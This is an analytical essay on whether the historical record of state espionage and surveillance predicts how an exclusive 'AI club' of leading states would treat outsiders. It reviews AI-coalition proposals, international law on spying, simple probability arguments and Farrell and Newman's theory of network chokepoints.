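# Espionage norms and whether the record of state surveillance predicts the conduct of an AI club

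## What is being compared and why it matters

An AI club is a small group of states that develops or controls the most advanced artificial intelligence under rules that exclude or restrict other countries. The states in the club are members, and those it excludes or restricts are outsiders. Nobody has built a full AI club yet, but several researchers and the head of one large AI company have drafted plans for one. These plans are mostly meant for transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change economies and the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution.

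Whether outsiders should fear such a club depends on how its members would treat them. No group of states has ever held a lead of this kind, so there is no direct evidence, and people argue from precedents such as state surveillance. For decades a few great powers, above all the United States, have collected other countries' secrets on a scale that most of those countries could not match. The surveillance record is what the public has learned about how states use superior spying capability, including phone taps on allied leaders and bulk collection of foreigners' messages. Critics of AI clubs think this record predicts how a club would behave. Defenders reply that it is a poor guide, because states tolerate spying from one another and spying has rarely led to coercion or conquest.

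### The inference in dispute

Written out, the critics' argument has four steps.

1. Great powers held exclusive spying capabilities, meaning capabilities that their targets could not match. They held them without an outside check, meaning a body or rival, independent of the holder, that can see and limit how the holder uses them. Both sides mostly accept that the targets could not keep up. Defenders are less sure that checks were missing, since rival powers were watching and spying back for much of the period.
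2. The great powers abused those capabilities. Defenders contest this step most. A critic counts listening to an ally's head of government as abuse in itself. A defender calls it ordinary statecraft and asks for cases in which the listening state went on to threaten or attack.
3. An AI club would hold a greater exclusive capability, also without an outside check. Hardly anyone who expects transformative AI disputes the word "greater". The designers of clubs do dispute the lack of a check, because several of them write inspections or consultation with allies into their plans.
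4. So an AI club would abuse its capability too. Defenders deny that this follows, even for a reader who grants everything before it. If the abuse of spying mostly consisted of more spying, then the record is a reason to expect a club to snoop. It is not much of a reason to expect a club to dictate terms or take territory.

Critics dispute the defenders' conclusion that the record is uninformative because spying rarely turned into coercion. They argue that spies seldom had the means to do more than listen. A state that reads a rival's cables learns what the rival wants, but it still needs an army or an embargo to act on that knowledge. Advanced AI might provide both the knowledge and the means to act on it.

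### Espionage, covert action, coercion, conquest

Espionage, also called intelligence collection, is the secret gathering of information about another state. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime Manhattan Project, committed espionage when he passed atomic bomb research to the Soviet Union. Covert action is a secret operation in which a state tries to change events abroad, not only to learn about them. In 1953, for example, American and British intelligence officers helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh.

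Coercion is the use of threats or harm to make another state do something or refrain from it. In 1956 the United States withheld financial support from Britain, whose currency was under heavy pressure, until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from Egypt. The withdrawal was a concession, an observable change of behaviour that the target makes under pressure. Conquest is the seizure of another state's territory or government by force, as when Iraq invaded and annexed Kuwait in August 1990.

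Much of the argument depends on where espionage ends and covert action begins. The charge of abuse is easy to defend if the surveillance record includes covert action such as coups and sabotage. Without covert action, the record is mostly eavesdropping, which states resent but seldom punish and which international law neither clearly allows nor clearly forbids.

Espionage and covert action are hard to separate in practice. The US Central Intelligence Agency does both, and an intruder who can copy files from a foreign network can often delete them too. Collection can even become covert action later, without any new capability. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party, which was espionage, and then released them during an election campaign, which was covert action.

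Writers on AI clubs classify espionage differently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists it among the coercive steps a worried adversary might take, alongside sanctions, cyberattacks and blockades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) treats intelligence gathering as a routine way to check compliance and reserves disruption as a last resort. The most usable test for separating espionage from covert action is purpose. A state engages in espionage when it uses secret access only to learn things, and in covert action when it uses that access to change what happens. This test is hard for the target to apply because it can usually see only the intrusion, not the purpose.

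### Who would be in, who would be out

The best-known design is a coalition of democracies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that democratic states share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend each other and share the intelligence their AI systems collect. He expects an enormous gap between members and outsiders. He imagines a country with powerful AI as having something like 100 million geniuses in a data centre, and says it could put 10 million of them to work on intelligence alone and another 10 million on military strategy. He compares a war between such a country and one only three years behind it to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

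The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies, then admit any less aligned country willing to meet its standards, and ideally grow to include the whole world. It would make staying out less and less attractive to countries that have not joined. That comes close to coercion, although refusing to sell one's own chips is a mild form of it.

Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards. The safeguards Amodei describes include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, limits on the government's purchase of citizens' data, and a right to good AI advice for people whom the state acts against. Almost all of them protect a country's own population. None limits what members may do to outsiders with the intelligence they pool, although critics who bring up surveillance have in mind how members treat outsiders.

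Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that the plan amounts to a closed group of states. He argues that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, not all of which are in friendly countries, and that people who must obey rules should have had some part in writing them. Developing countries appear in the June essay only as recipients of benefits. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation system, which was built for rivals as well as friends. He wants a body with authority beyond any one coalition to certify the most dangerous AI systems and, if necessary, restrict them. Such a body would be an outside check in the full sense. Ryan concedes that verification is hard. In 2001 the United States walked away from a decade of talks on inspections for biological weapons.

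Amodei has since become open to talks with China, but still treats it as outside the club. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI development in steps: outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments as far as it can be verified. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that the United States should seek safety coordination with China while maintaining export controls, and that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

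Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would form the first Executive Council. They could add other powerful states, and ordinary membership would be open to as many countries as possible. The agreement aims to stop anyone from building the most advanced AI, so its limits would bind members too. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations (a measure of the computing used in training), which is less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

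States that join would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refuse would face export controls, then sanctions, and finally whatever other means members choose for disrupting a dangerous project.

The leaders of an agreement of this kind would have a surveillance advantage over everyone else, since their intelligence agencies would help to find the world's chips and watch the researchers, but they would not have a superior AI model to misuse. The United States and China could each catch the other cheating, but a small country outside the club would have no such protector if the two agreed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use this sort of monitoring for authoritarian ends, but argue that uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of the same thing. Critics of AI clubs are alarmed by the record of American surveillance,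 including surveillance of Americans, while Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for the powers their plan needs and as proof that such monitoring can be done.

Belfield describes a joint project that would build frontier AI instead of stopping it. The United States would lead, joined by allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and by the big AI and chip companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs and get limited access while the United States has priority access to the results. He thinks joint voting is unlikely, and that the US government would make the decisions and inform or consult its allies. The computers would be in the United States under American security. Over time, chip makers might sell their best products to the project first, and perhaps exclusively.

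Belfield would keep China out because he thinks the risk of theft is too great and chip restrictions would keep it from competing. To reassure China, the project could share edited safety results with it and even accept inspections modeled on nuclear arms control. He also argues that a leader planning a surprise attack with advanced AI would have to win over several governments and companies in secret, which is harder than giving an order. For that reason he ranks an allied project above a purely American or purely corporate one on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, though last on feasibility. The weak point is the decision rule, because allies who can only complain or leave are a check only to the extent that Washington needs their money, chips and talent, and that need could shrink once the project has succeeded.

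States that expect to be left out also have a plan. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative) addresses what it calls bridge powers, countries with substantial AI talent and money but too little of either to compete alone. (This is Adrien Abecassis; the co-author of the US–China draft is David Abecassis.) It puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Bridge powers can rent foreign AI and become dependent, or avoid it and fall behind.

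Their fears about dependence resemble those in the surveillance debate. A frontier state could copy the sensitive data that passes through its models, or it could degrade or cut off the service, as the US government did in June 2026 when it temporarily ended foreign access to two leading models. They propose pooling computers, data and researchers, and count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. Participants could range from founding members to research partners, each with access to the models in proportion to its contribution.

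The result would still be an AI club. Abecassis and colleagues advertise privileged access for members' industries and a stronger position relative to countries that stay out, so a poor country with nothing to contribute might be left out of this club too. One of their arguments applies to every design: a single state faces few internal obstacles to withholding AI from others, whereas members with differing interests would find it harder to agree on a blanket refusal.

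Governments have so far come nowhere near this. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, pitched a US-led alliance on AI rules to leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies over a private lunch in June 2026. Canada backed the idea, but nothing binding came of it. The nearest existing arrangement is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Washington moved to expand it that same month, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026), and in November the United States and nine partners signed its declaration. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, so it does not yet have much effect on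 countries outside the group.

### What "poor guide" could mean

A defender who calls the surveillance record a poor guide to all this might mean that it is irrelevant, that it is weak evidence, or that it misleads in a known direction. These are different claims, and a little probability helps to keep them apart. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, can take this form:

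odds of abuse after seeing the record = odds before × (chance of such a record if clubs would abuse their power ÷ chance of such a record if they would not)

The record is irrelevant if the fraction equals 1. That would be so if every state able to spy did, because spying would then not distinguish restrained states from ruthless ones. The record is weak evidence if the fraction is a little above 1. Someone who starts out thinking abuse is 30% likely would raise that estimate to 34% if the fraction is 1.2, and to 68% if it is 5. Nobody has measured the fraction, and much of the disagreement over precedent is about its size.

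The record of state surveillance might understate the danger of an AI club, because spies lacked the power to act on what they learned and because agencies hide their worst conduct. Or it might overstate the danger, because spies work in secret under vague law, while a club could have published rules, inspectors and members free to leave. Someone who could show which error is larger could still use the record as a lower or upper limit on the danger to expect.

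Defenders cannot call the surveillance record irrelevant and also take reassurance from how seldom spying has led to coercion, because that finding comes from the same record.

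## The case that tolerated spying tells us little

The strongest defense of AI clubs rests on a narrow claim, that nearly every state, including careful ones, spies when it can. If that is true, the fact that a state has spied is poor evidence of what else it would do with a great advantage. Defenders do not have to show that spying is harmless or that the great powers behaved well.

No single writer makes the whole argument. Lubin (2020), in *The Liberty to Spy*, holds that states accept spying as part of their relations, and Baker (2003), in *Tolerance of International Espionage*, holds that it helps them cooperate. Neither was writing about AI. Defenders of the argument cite data on cyber operations for the claim that spying rarely turns into coercion. The last step, that spying predicts little because nearly every state does it, is a matter of probability.

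### Why a common habit is weak evidence

Some invented numbers illustrate that step. Suppose every state is either restrained, meaning that it would use a large advantage with care, or abusive, meaning that it would use the advantage to dominate others. A restrained state spies with probability 0.90 and an abusive one with probability 0.95. An observer who puts the chance that a state is abusive at 50% then learns that it spies. The new estimate is

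0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

so the observer has moved from 50% to about 51%. Evidence three times likelier to come from an abusive state than from a restrained one would have moved the same observer to 75%.

An observer would learn more from a capable state's decision not to spy than from its decision to spy. With these numbers, a restrained state abstains with probability 0.10 and an abusive one with probability 0.05, so an observer who saw a state abstain would cut the estimated probability that it is abusive to about 33%. But capable states hardly ever abstain.

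The surveillance record contains hundreds of cases, but they are not independent, so the small shifts from each do not simply add up. Ten independent cases like the one above would bring the observer to about 63%. But a government that has built a large eavesdropping agency will point it at many targets for much the same reasons, so the tenth target adds little evidence beyond the first.

A better reply from critics is that "it spied" leaves out most of what is known. Observers often know whom a state spied on and what it wanted, and sometimes what it did with the information. Some of those details could easily be three times as likely to come from an abusive state as from another state. The defenders' argument therefore applies only to the bare fact of spying, and they have to make it again for each kind of spying.

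### Spying in international law

How much spying reveals about a state also depends on whether spying breaks a rule. Lawyers have disagreed about this since at least May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Lubin summarises three classic answers from papers written for a 1961 meeting of the American Society of International Law. Quincy Wright considered espionage an "illegal intervention" in another country's affairs and wanted states to act against it together. Julius Stone thought the world already lived under a "system of reciprocally tolerated espionage". Richard Falk wrote that espionage had "the peculiar quality of being tolerated but illegal". He doubted that arguing about its legality was much use, but he also thought espionage was too destabilising for the usual justifications to work.

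In Wright's view, the surveillance record is a long list of offences, while in Stone's it mostly shows states taking part in a common practice. Falk's position complicates both views because it describes states breaking a rule that everybody expects them to break.

Writers who think spying lawful often start from the *Lotus* case of 1927. Turkey had prosecuted the French officer in charge of a French steamer, the *Lotus*, after it collided with a Turkish ship and eight Turks died. The international court of the time found no rule against the prosecution, and held that nobody may presume limits on a state's freedom. Pereira and da Silva (2025), in *The Legality of International Espionage Based on the Nature of the Target*, apply the same reasoning to human spies. They conclude that peacetime espionage is lawful unless diplomats carry it out or are its targets, because no treaty forbids it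 in general and states everywhere practise it. That exception is large, since many spies work in embassies.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage "does not per se violate international law", although the method might. An agent who secretly enters another country and plugs an infected flash drive into its systems violates that country's sovereignty, but a state that collects the same information by satellite, or from messages crossing its own territory, does not.

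Lubin's account suits the defenders best, because it explains why states spy and also complain about spying. He uses the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a claim-right and a liberty. A claim-right puts a duty on somebody else, so if I have a claim-right to be paid, you must pay me. A liberty only means that I have no duty to refrain, and others may still try to stop me. Lubin thinks spying is a liberty, so one state may spy on another, and the other may hunt the spies, jail them, expel diplomats and protest.

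Lubin's best example is the quarrel between Germany and the United States. When Chancellor Angela Merkel learned in 2013 that the Americans had been monitoring her communications, she said that spying among friends "is simply not done". Germany joined Brazil in promoting a UN resolution on digital privacy, and in 2014 it told the top American intelligence official in Berlin to leave. It later emerged that Germany's own foreign intelligence service had spied on European ministries and companies at American request, and also on the Vatican and the charity Oxfam. Lubin thinks the governments were at liberty both to spy and to object to being spied on, though many people would call this hypocrisy.

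The liberty to spy that Lubin defends is narrow. It excludes covert action, election interference, offensive cyber intrusions and assassination. It applies only between states, since constitutions and statutes restrict what a government may do to its own people. He accepts it only for protecting national security and supporting international peace and stability.

### How spying can help states to cooperate

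Baker goes further than tolerating spying, since he thinks states are better off when they can spy on one another.

1. States would gain from agreements on security, such as arms limits, but each fears that the others will cheat.
2. The checks written into such agreements are weak. A state that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. India hid its preparations for a nuclear test in the late 1990s because it knew when satellites would pass overhead. No satellite can see inside a closed building, or into a leader's intentions.
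3. States can also falsify what they declare about themselves.
4. Spying fills some of these gaps. It can expose a false declaration, and it can also confirm a true one, which makes the next agreement easier.
5. So states sign agreements that they would otherwise refuse.

Baker adds that legislators may reject a treaty that lets foreign inspectors roam the country. If both governments know they can rely on spies, they can settle for a weaker inspection clause and still sign. Spying also helps negotiators find out what the other side actually wants before anything is signed.

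Baker's reasoning is plausible, but he does not compare agreements reached with and without good intelligence, so the size of the effect is unknown. His North Korean example also raises doubts about his argument. In 2002 North Korea revealed a secret nuclear weapons programme, eight years after agreeing to a freeze. Baker says effective espionage might have caught the cheating early, when a diplomatic solution was still possible. That may be so, but the United States had one of the best-funded intelligence systems in the world during those eight years, and the confidence it gave Washington was misplaced. In *Cyber Espionage and International Law*, Buchan takes the opposite view of state cyber espionage, which he regards as a threat to international peace.

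Kapp (2007), in *Spying for Peace*, a master's paper at the University of Chicago, asks why states have never regulated peacetime spying, and gives five reasons:

- Nobody could enforce the rules.
- With so much at stake, states would give little weight to the future rewards of keeping their word.
- A state that stopped while its rivals carried on would pay dearly.
- Rules would affect strong states differently from weak ones.
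- States see some benefit in being watched, because a rival that knows their intentions is less likely to panic.

Only the last of these is Baker's argument. The first three describe states that cannot stop spying, so they would explain the lack of rules just as well if spying did nothing but harm. Toleration is therefore poor evidence that spying is benign. This weakens the defenders' case less than it might seem to, because their argument from probability depends on spying being common, and a practice can be common because nobody knows how to end it.

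### Treaties that protect the watching

In arms control, toleration of spying has become written law. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests relied on each side watching from outside the other's borders, with seismic stations, aircraft and satellites. Soviet lawyers had argued in the same period that any foreign spying on their country, even from outside its territory, violated its sovereignty, but Moscow had dropped that position by 1972. Under the SALT I agreement, which limited long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, each party would check on the other with national technical means, a term for satellites and other remote sensors. Each party also promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Later agreements, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 2010 New START treaty, repeated these terms.

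Lubin explains that, in Hohfeld's terms, these clauses turn a liberty into a claim-right. Before 1972 the Soviet Union was free to hide its missile sites from American satellites. Afterwards it owed the United States a duty not to, at least where the treaties applied. The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies similarly required members to admit unarmed observation flights into their airspace. States can also agree not to spy on one another. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, allegedly have such an understanding, although President Obama said in 2014 that America had no such agreement with any country.

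The 1972 clauses are the strongest legal evidence the defenders have, because two hostile superpowers agreed in writing to let themselves be watched. But Baker notes that none of the treaties authorising technical monitoring specifically legitimises espionage, by which he means deceitful collection by human agents. The 1972 clauses also protected satellite monitoring only when it was used to check compliance with that agreement, and both countries were able to do it.

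### The same norm in plans for AI

Scher and colleagues borrowed language from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for one clause of their draft US–China agreement on AI. Under it, each party would use its national technical means to check the others and would promise not to interfere or conceal. They count signals collection among those means, along with satellite imagery, so the two governments might argue over whether encrypting a laboratory's messages is concealment.

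The draft also follows Baker's logic quite closely. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus, and at most 20 times a year in any one country. Since the United States and China would be the council's first members, either could presumably block an inspection on its own territory. To compensate, each would run its own verification effort based on its intelligence agencies, and the agreement's technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues decided against giving that body its own spies. They thought doing so would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because governments afraid of superintelligence would already have strong reason to watch.

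The parties make the promises not to interfere or conceal only to one another, and the draft encourages them to help one another detect dangerous AI work in countries that have not joined. Those countries would be watched without gaining a right to watch the parties in return.

The draft also sets out in advance how spying could lead to the use of force. On credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was building superintelligence, a party could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. The draft makes these a last resort, forbids using them as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime, and has the council review each one afterwards. The other parties would agree not to retaliate. The draft cites as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air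 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

AI companies have had to take a position on spying as well. Anthropic was negotiating with the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, over how the military could use its model, Claude. The department wanted contractors to accept any lawful use. Amodei (2026) replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, that the company supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence but would not allow mass domestic surveillance. He also refused fully autonomous weapons because he considered current systems too unreliable. The department had threatened to drop the company, label it a supply chain risk, and force it to accept the department's terms under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

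Amodei drew the line almost exactly where Lubin does, holding that spying between states is acceptable but that a government's spying on its own people needs much stricter limits. Most of his reasons, though, have nothing to do with borders. He observes that the US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each item may be harmless, but powerful AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and at huge scale. AI could do the same to people in Brazil or Kenya. The distinction rests on the older idea that a democratic government owes its own citizens protections that it does not owe foreigners.

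The defenders take the episode as evidence that the norm has carried over to AI with little change, and that at least one supplier would keep to it under heavy pressure. But the norm here was a company's condition of sale, and the government it was selling to was resisting it. The statement also lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the American government's existing uses of Claude, so the same product is used both to learn secrets and to act on them.

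### If most spying is illegal anyway

Some lawyers reject the idea that states have legalised spying by doing it for centuries. Navarrete and Buchan (2019), in *Out of the Legal Wilderness*, concede that international law has no rule about espionage as such, but many acts of spying break its rules on territory, the sea and diplomatic premises. The usual answer is that custom has created an exception, because nearly all states spy nearly all the time. Custom, however, requires public practice and a belief that the practice is lawful, and Navarrete and Buchan find that spying meets neither requirement. States spy in secret, and when caught they deny it, refuse to comment, plead a mistake or offer non-legal excuses.

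Terry, in *The Riddle of the Sands*, goes further and concludes that most, if not all, peacetime spying is clearly unlawful. He quotes American Secretary of State Christian Herter, who told senators in 1960 that "all espionage is a violation of sovereignty". The International Court of Justice has avoided the question. When Iran tried to excuse the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by alleging that it was a nest of spies, the court ruled in 1980 that even proven spying would not have justified taking hostages, without deciding whether spying itself was lawful.

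Lubin replies that states do act on a sense of entitlement and lack only the vocabulary to express it. If spying is a liberty, he says, its victims can be expected to protest. But if both spying and complaints about spying support his theory, it is hard to see what a government could do that would count against it. Navarrete and Buchan have the stronger argument, and Moulin, in *Cyber espionage in international law*, offers a simpler explanation of the silence, which is that governments avoid making rules so that they can keep spying while guarding against the spying of others.

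Even if most spying is illegal, the probability argument still holds. If careful governments break the rules against spying about as often as ruthless ones, a violation is little evidence of which kind a government is. Similarly, most drivers sometimes exceed the speed limit, so knowing that someone has done so is little help in judging whether he would flee the scene of an accident.

The objection does weaken another argument that defenders often make, that an AI club would be safer than a spy agency because it would have published rules. If Terry is right, rules already protected foreigners from spies, and states that had accepted those rules routinely broke them wherever they could do so in secret and gain by it. That is fairly good evidence that club members would break rules protecting outsiders whenever nobody could check, though it is no evidence that they would conquer anybody.

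### States that cannot spy back

Stone described espionage as "reciprocally tolerated", but many states have had little ability to spy in return. On this objection, a country with no satellites and a handful of intelligence officers had to put up with spying by stronger countries and was never part of a bargain.

Baker has a partial answer. Human spies are much cheaper than satellites, and poorer states use them too. Namibia set up its first central intelligence service in the 1990s, citing terrorism, ethnic conflict and smuggling. So nearly all states spy, though their means are very unequal. A defender could add, following Lubin, that a liberty does not depend on equal ability, since the slowest runner in a race is as free to win it as anyone else.

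The freedom to spy is still worth little to the states least able to use it. Kapp's fourth reason, that rules would affect strong and weak states differently, suggests that leaving spying unregulated does so too. The methods that the *Tallinn Manual* rule most easily permits, satellites and the interception of traffic passing through one's own territory, belong mainly to rich countries with big networks, even though the rule looks neutral. Navarrete and Buchan, in a passage that Lubin quotes and disputes, suggest that most states want to spy for their own benefit but are "reluctant to see these benefits generalized to more powerful peers".

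A second difficulty is that the defenders' best evidence comes from pairs of states that could hurt each other. The Soviet Union let American satellites pass overhead when it had satellites and missiles of its own, so Moscow could have retaliated if Washington had misused what it saw. An outsider facing a club that holds transformative AI would be in a position much more like that of Timor-Leste, whose cabinet offices Australia bugged in 2004 while the two were negotiating over undersea gas. Restraint between equals may show only that equals deter each other. Evidence of how a club would treat outsiders has to come from lopsided cases, and the Cold War treaties provide almost no evidence about those.

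### Spying that warns and spying that prepares

Stone himself did not think all espionage deserved the same tolerance. He wanted to welcome its "red-light" function, which is to warn a state that an attack is coming, and limit its "green-light" function, which is to help a state carry out an attack of its own, but he left open how to limit it. Falk proposed a similar legal test, under which an act of spying has a better claim to be lawful if the information contributes to defensive policies than if it contributes to aggressive ones.

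The distinction is more useful than the word "spying" alone, because a restrained state has every reason to want warning of an attack and much less reason to plan one. Baker's example of useful warning is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. CIA agents reported that ships were unloading missile parts, which led to U-2 flights over the island. The photographs showed missile sites, and an informant in the Soviet military had supplied drawings of similar ones in Russia. Baker thinks the right of self-defence in the UN Charter would be hollow if states could not spy to learn of an impending attack.

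Intelligence collection looks much the same whether the purpose is defense or attack. Baker says that a defender must learn an enemy's intentions, capabilities and weaknesses, and an attacker needs the same information. Lubin describes how armed forces build up files on possible targets in peacetime, with coordinates, aerial footage and notes on nearby hospitals or homes. Israel's military calls them "target banks". These files make strikes possible, but Lubin argues that the laws of war practically require them, since an army that must spare civilians has to know where they are.

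Lubin therefore asks about the purpose of the spying, and he names four kinds that he considers abusive.

The first is spying for personal interests. In 2012 Jana Nagyová was chief of staff to the Czech prime minister, Petr Nečas, and was having an affair with him. She had military intelligence collect damaging information on his wife to hurry the couple's divorce, and a court later sentenced her to two years in prison. The case was about two officials' personal lives and has little bearing on how states use power over other states.

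Lubin's next kind is spying used to commit an international wrong, such as genocide or the annexation of territory. He mentions Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea, where Russian intelligence had spent years recruiting inside Ukraine's security services. An observer would learn what mattered about Russia from the annexation, and hardly anything more from finding that spies had helped.

The remaining two kinds are spying to benefit companies and spying to exploit post-colonial relations. President Obama barred American agencies in 2014 from collecting secrets to give American firms a competitive advantage, and the United States and China reached an understanding against commercial cyber theft in 2015, though the *Tallinn Manual* experts did not go as far as calling the prohibition a binding rule. Lubin's post-colonial example is Timor-Leste. These cases could move an observer well away from 51%,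 because the spying is how the state takes something from the victim, and a restrained state would have had good reason to refrain.

The number of cases under those headings depends on how broadly one reads "national security", and Lubin reads it quite broadly. Britain and the United States spied on the other members of the UN Security Council before the vote on the Iraq war. Lubin thinks this undermined the council's independence, but he would tolerate it because it served the two countries' security. Stone might well have called the spying a green light, since its purpose was to win approval for an invasion.

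A state that alleges a bad purpose must also prove it, because an abuse of rights "cannot be presumed", according to a 1926 ruling that Lubin cites. The proof is usually in the spying state's own classified files. Agencies have the most to lose from disclosure when the purpose was bad, so the most informative cases are probably the least likely to become public.

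## The case that exclusive capability invites abuse

Critics of AI clubs can accept that careful governments spy nearly as often as ruthless ones. In their strongest argument, they expect a government with a capability nobody else can match, and no outside check on its use, to find more and more uses for it until something stops it. Abuse here means using the capability to gain at the expense of people who pose no threat. The argument holds even if spying is lawful and useful and the government starts out with good intentions.

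### How the uses widen

Imagine a government that uses a capability on a target only when

value of the use > cost of the use + (chance of exposure × loss if exposed)

To illustrate this rule with invented numbers, suppose warning of an attack is worth 50 to the government and a look at a foreign company's secret bid is worth 5. The capability costs 30 to build and 2 per use. Each use also carries a 10% chance of exposure, which would mean a loss of 100 from retaliation and embarrassment, or an expected loss of 10. The government builds the capability to get the warning, since 30 + 2 + 10 = 42 is less than 50. It leaves the bid alone, because another use would cost 2 + 10 = 12 and gain only 5. Now suppose the company's home country is too weak to retaliate, so the loss from exposure would be only 20. Stealing the bid would then cost 2 + 2 = 4, so the government steals it, although its values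 have not changed.

A state caught spying loses little when its target cannot retaliate. Timor-Leste, for example, had little to threaten Australia with. Even rich countries may hold back because they need the stronger state's help. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, note that America's European allies relied heavily on American surveillance data for their own security. Such reliance gives an ally a reason to keep its protests short.

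Secrecy makes a programme less likely to be exposed and keeps critics from hearing about it while it is still easy to stop. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration began a surveillance programme called STELLARWIND. It alarmed some of the administration's own officials, and Justice Department lawyers eventually found it illegal. Other programmes soon replaced it. The public learned about them in detail only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, released the agency's documents. Congress then partly limited the government's access to Americans' data, while foreigners got a presidential directive meant to reassure allies.

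Each use also makes the next one easier, because most of the effort goes into getting access. The NSA could copy data in bulk and search it later for other purposes. It valued the phone company AT&T partly for its links with other phone and internet companies, which let the agency reach their traffic too. Trained staff and legal opinions can also be reused.

When access is easy and exposure is unlikely or harmless, a government may use a capability for purposes that would never have led it to build one. Its aims could drift from defence to advantage without anybody deciding that they should. The US Senate's Church Committee documented such drift inside the United States in the 1970s, but the evidence about spying on foreigners is weaker. The NSA has always had a broad remit to collect foreign intelligence, so tapping Chancellor Merkel's phone may not have been a departure from its purpose.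 Governments can also stop the drift themselves, as President Obama did with his 2014 ban on commercial spying. But he acted months after Snowden had exposed the agencies, and a critic would expect a government to restrain itself only after exposure.

### Hubs, panopticons and chokepoints

The political scientists Farrell and Newman have a theory of how a state can gain an exclusive capability that nobody planned. They treat the world economy as a set of networks, each made up of nodes, such as banks or servers, and the ties between them. A few nodes, the hubs, have far more ties than the rest.

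Hubs form for ordinary commercial reasons. A new node is more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties. In the simplest models the chance is proportional to the number of existing ties, so a bank with 30 ties is 15 times as likely as a bank with 2 to gain the next one. Many services also become more valuable to each user as more people join, and central nodes gain more information because more traffic passes through them. Once nearly everyone uses the same network, a challenger with a better product must still persuade many users to switch at the same time.

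The internet shows how strong this pull is. Its designers wanted a network without a centre, in which messages could route around any blockage. But when Farrell and Newman wrote, about 300 cables carried 97% of the traffic between continents. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them near the Egyptian coast, and large parts of the Middle East and South Asia lost their connections. Farrell and Newman also cite an estimate that 70% of the world's web traffic passed through data centres in Northern Virginia.

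Older theories of globalisation were more optimistic. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, leading writers on interdependence, expected countries to depend on each other in ways that would become more balanced over time. But Farrell and Newman argue that networks tend to become more lopsided as they grow, and that the hubs are mostly in rich countries, above all the United States.

Governments that control the hubs gain two kinds of power. The panopticon effect is the information a state gains because other people's data passes through networks it controls. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one person could watch everybody else. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said of the American advantage, "This is a home game for us." The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from a network, which hurts them because any way around the hub is much less efficient.

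To use either effect, a state needs a hub on its territory, laws that oblige the companies running the hub to cooperate, and an agency able to enforce those laws. The United States had the NSA and the power to compel technology companies to hand over foreigners' records. For finance, it had the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces sanctions. The European Union had important hubs but weaker tools. Its financial regulation was fragmented, and its privacy laws limited how much data internet companies could collect or keep, which left European governments less to read. States that share control of a hub have to agree before any of them can make full use of it.

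### From watching to cutting off

Critics often assume that a state which can watch a network will eventually cut people off from it. They have some reason to, because both depend on control of the same hub, and a state that watches the traffic learns where a cut would hurt. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Harold James on Britain before the First World War. Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, which gave its military planners unusual knowledge of how strategic goods moved and how an enemy's supplies might be interrupted. The government also drew up extensive plans to use its near monopoly of the communications behind international trade against enemy economies. The United States first read messages on SWIFT, the bank-messaging network, after 2001, and then joined the EU in forcing the network to expel Iranian banks in 2012.

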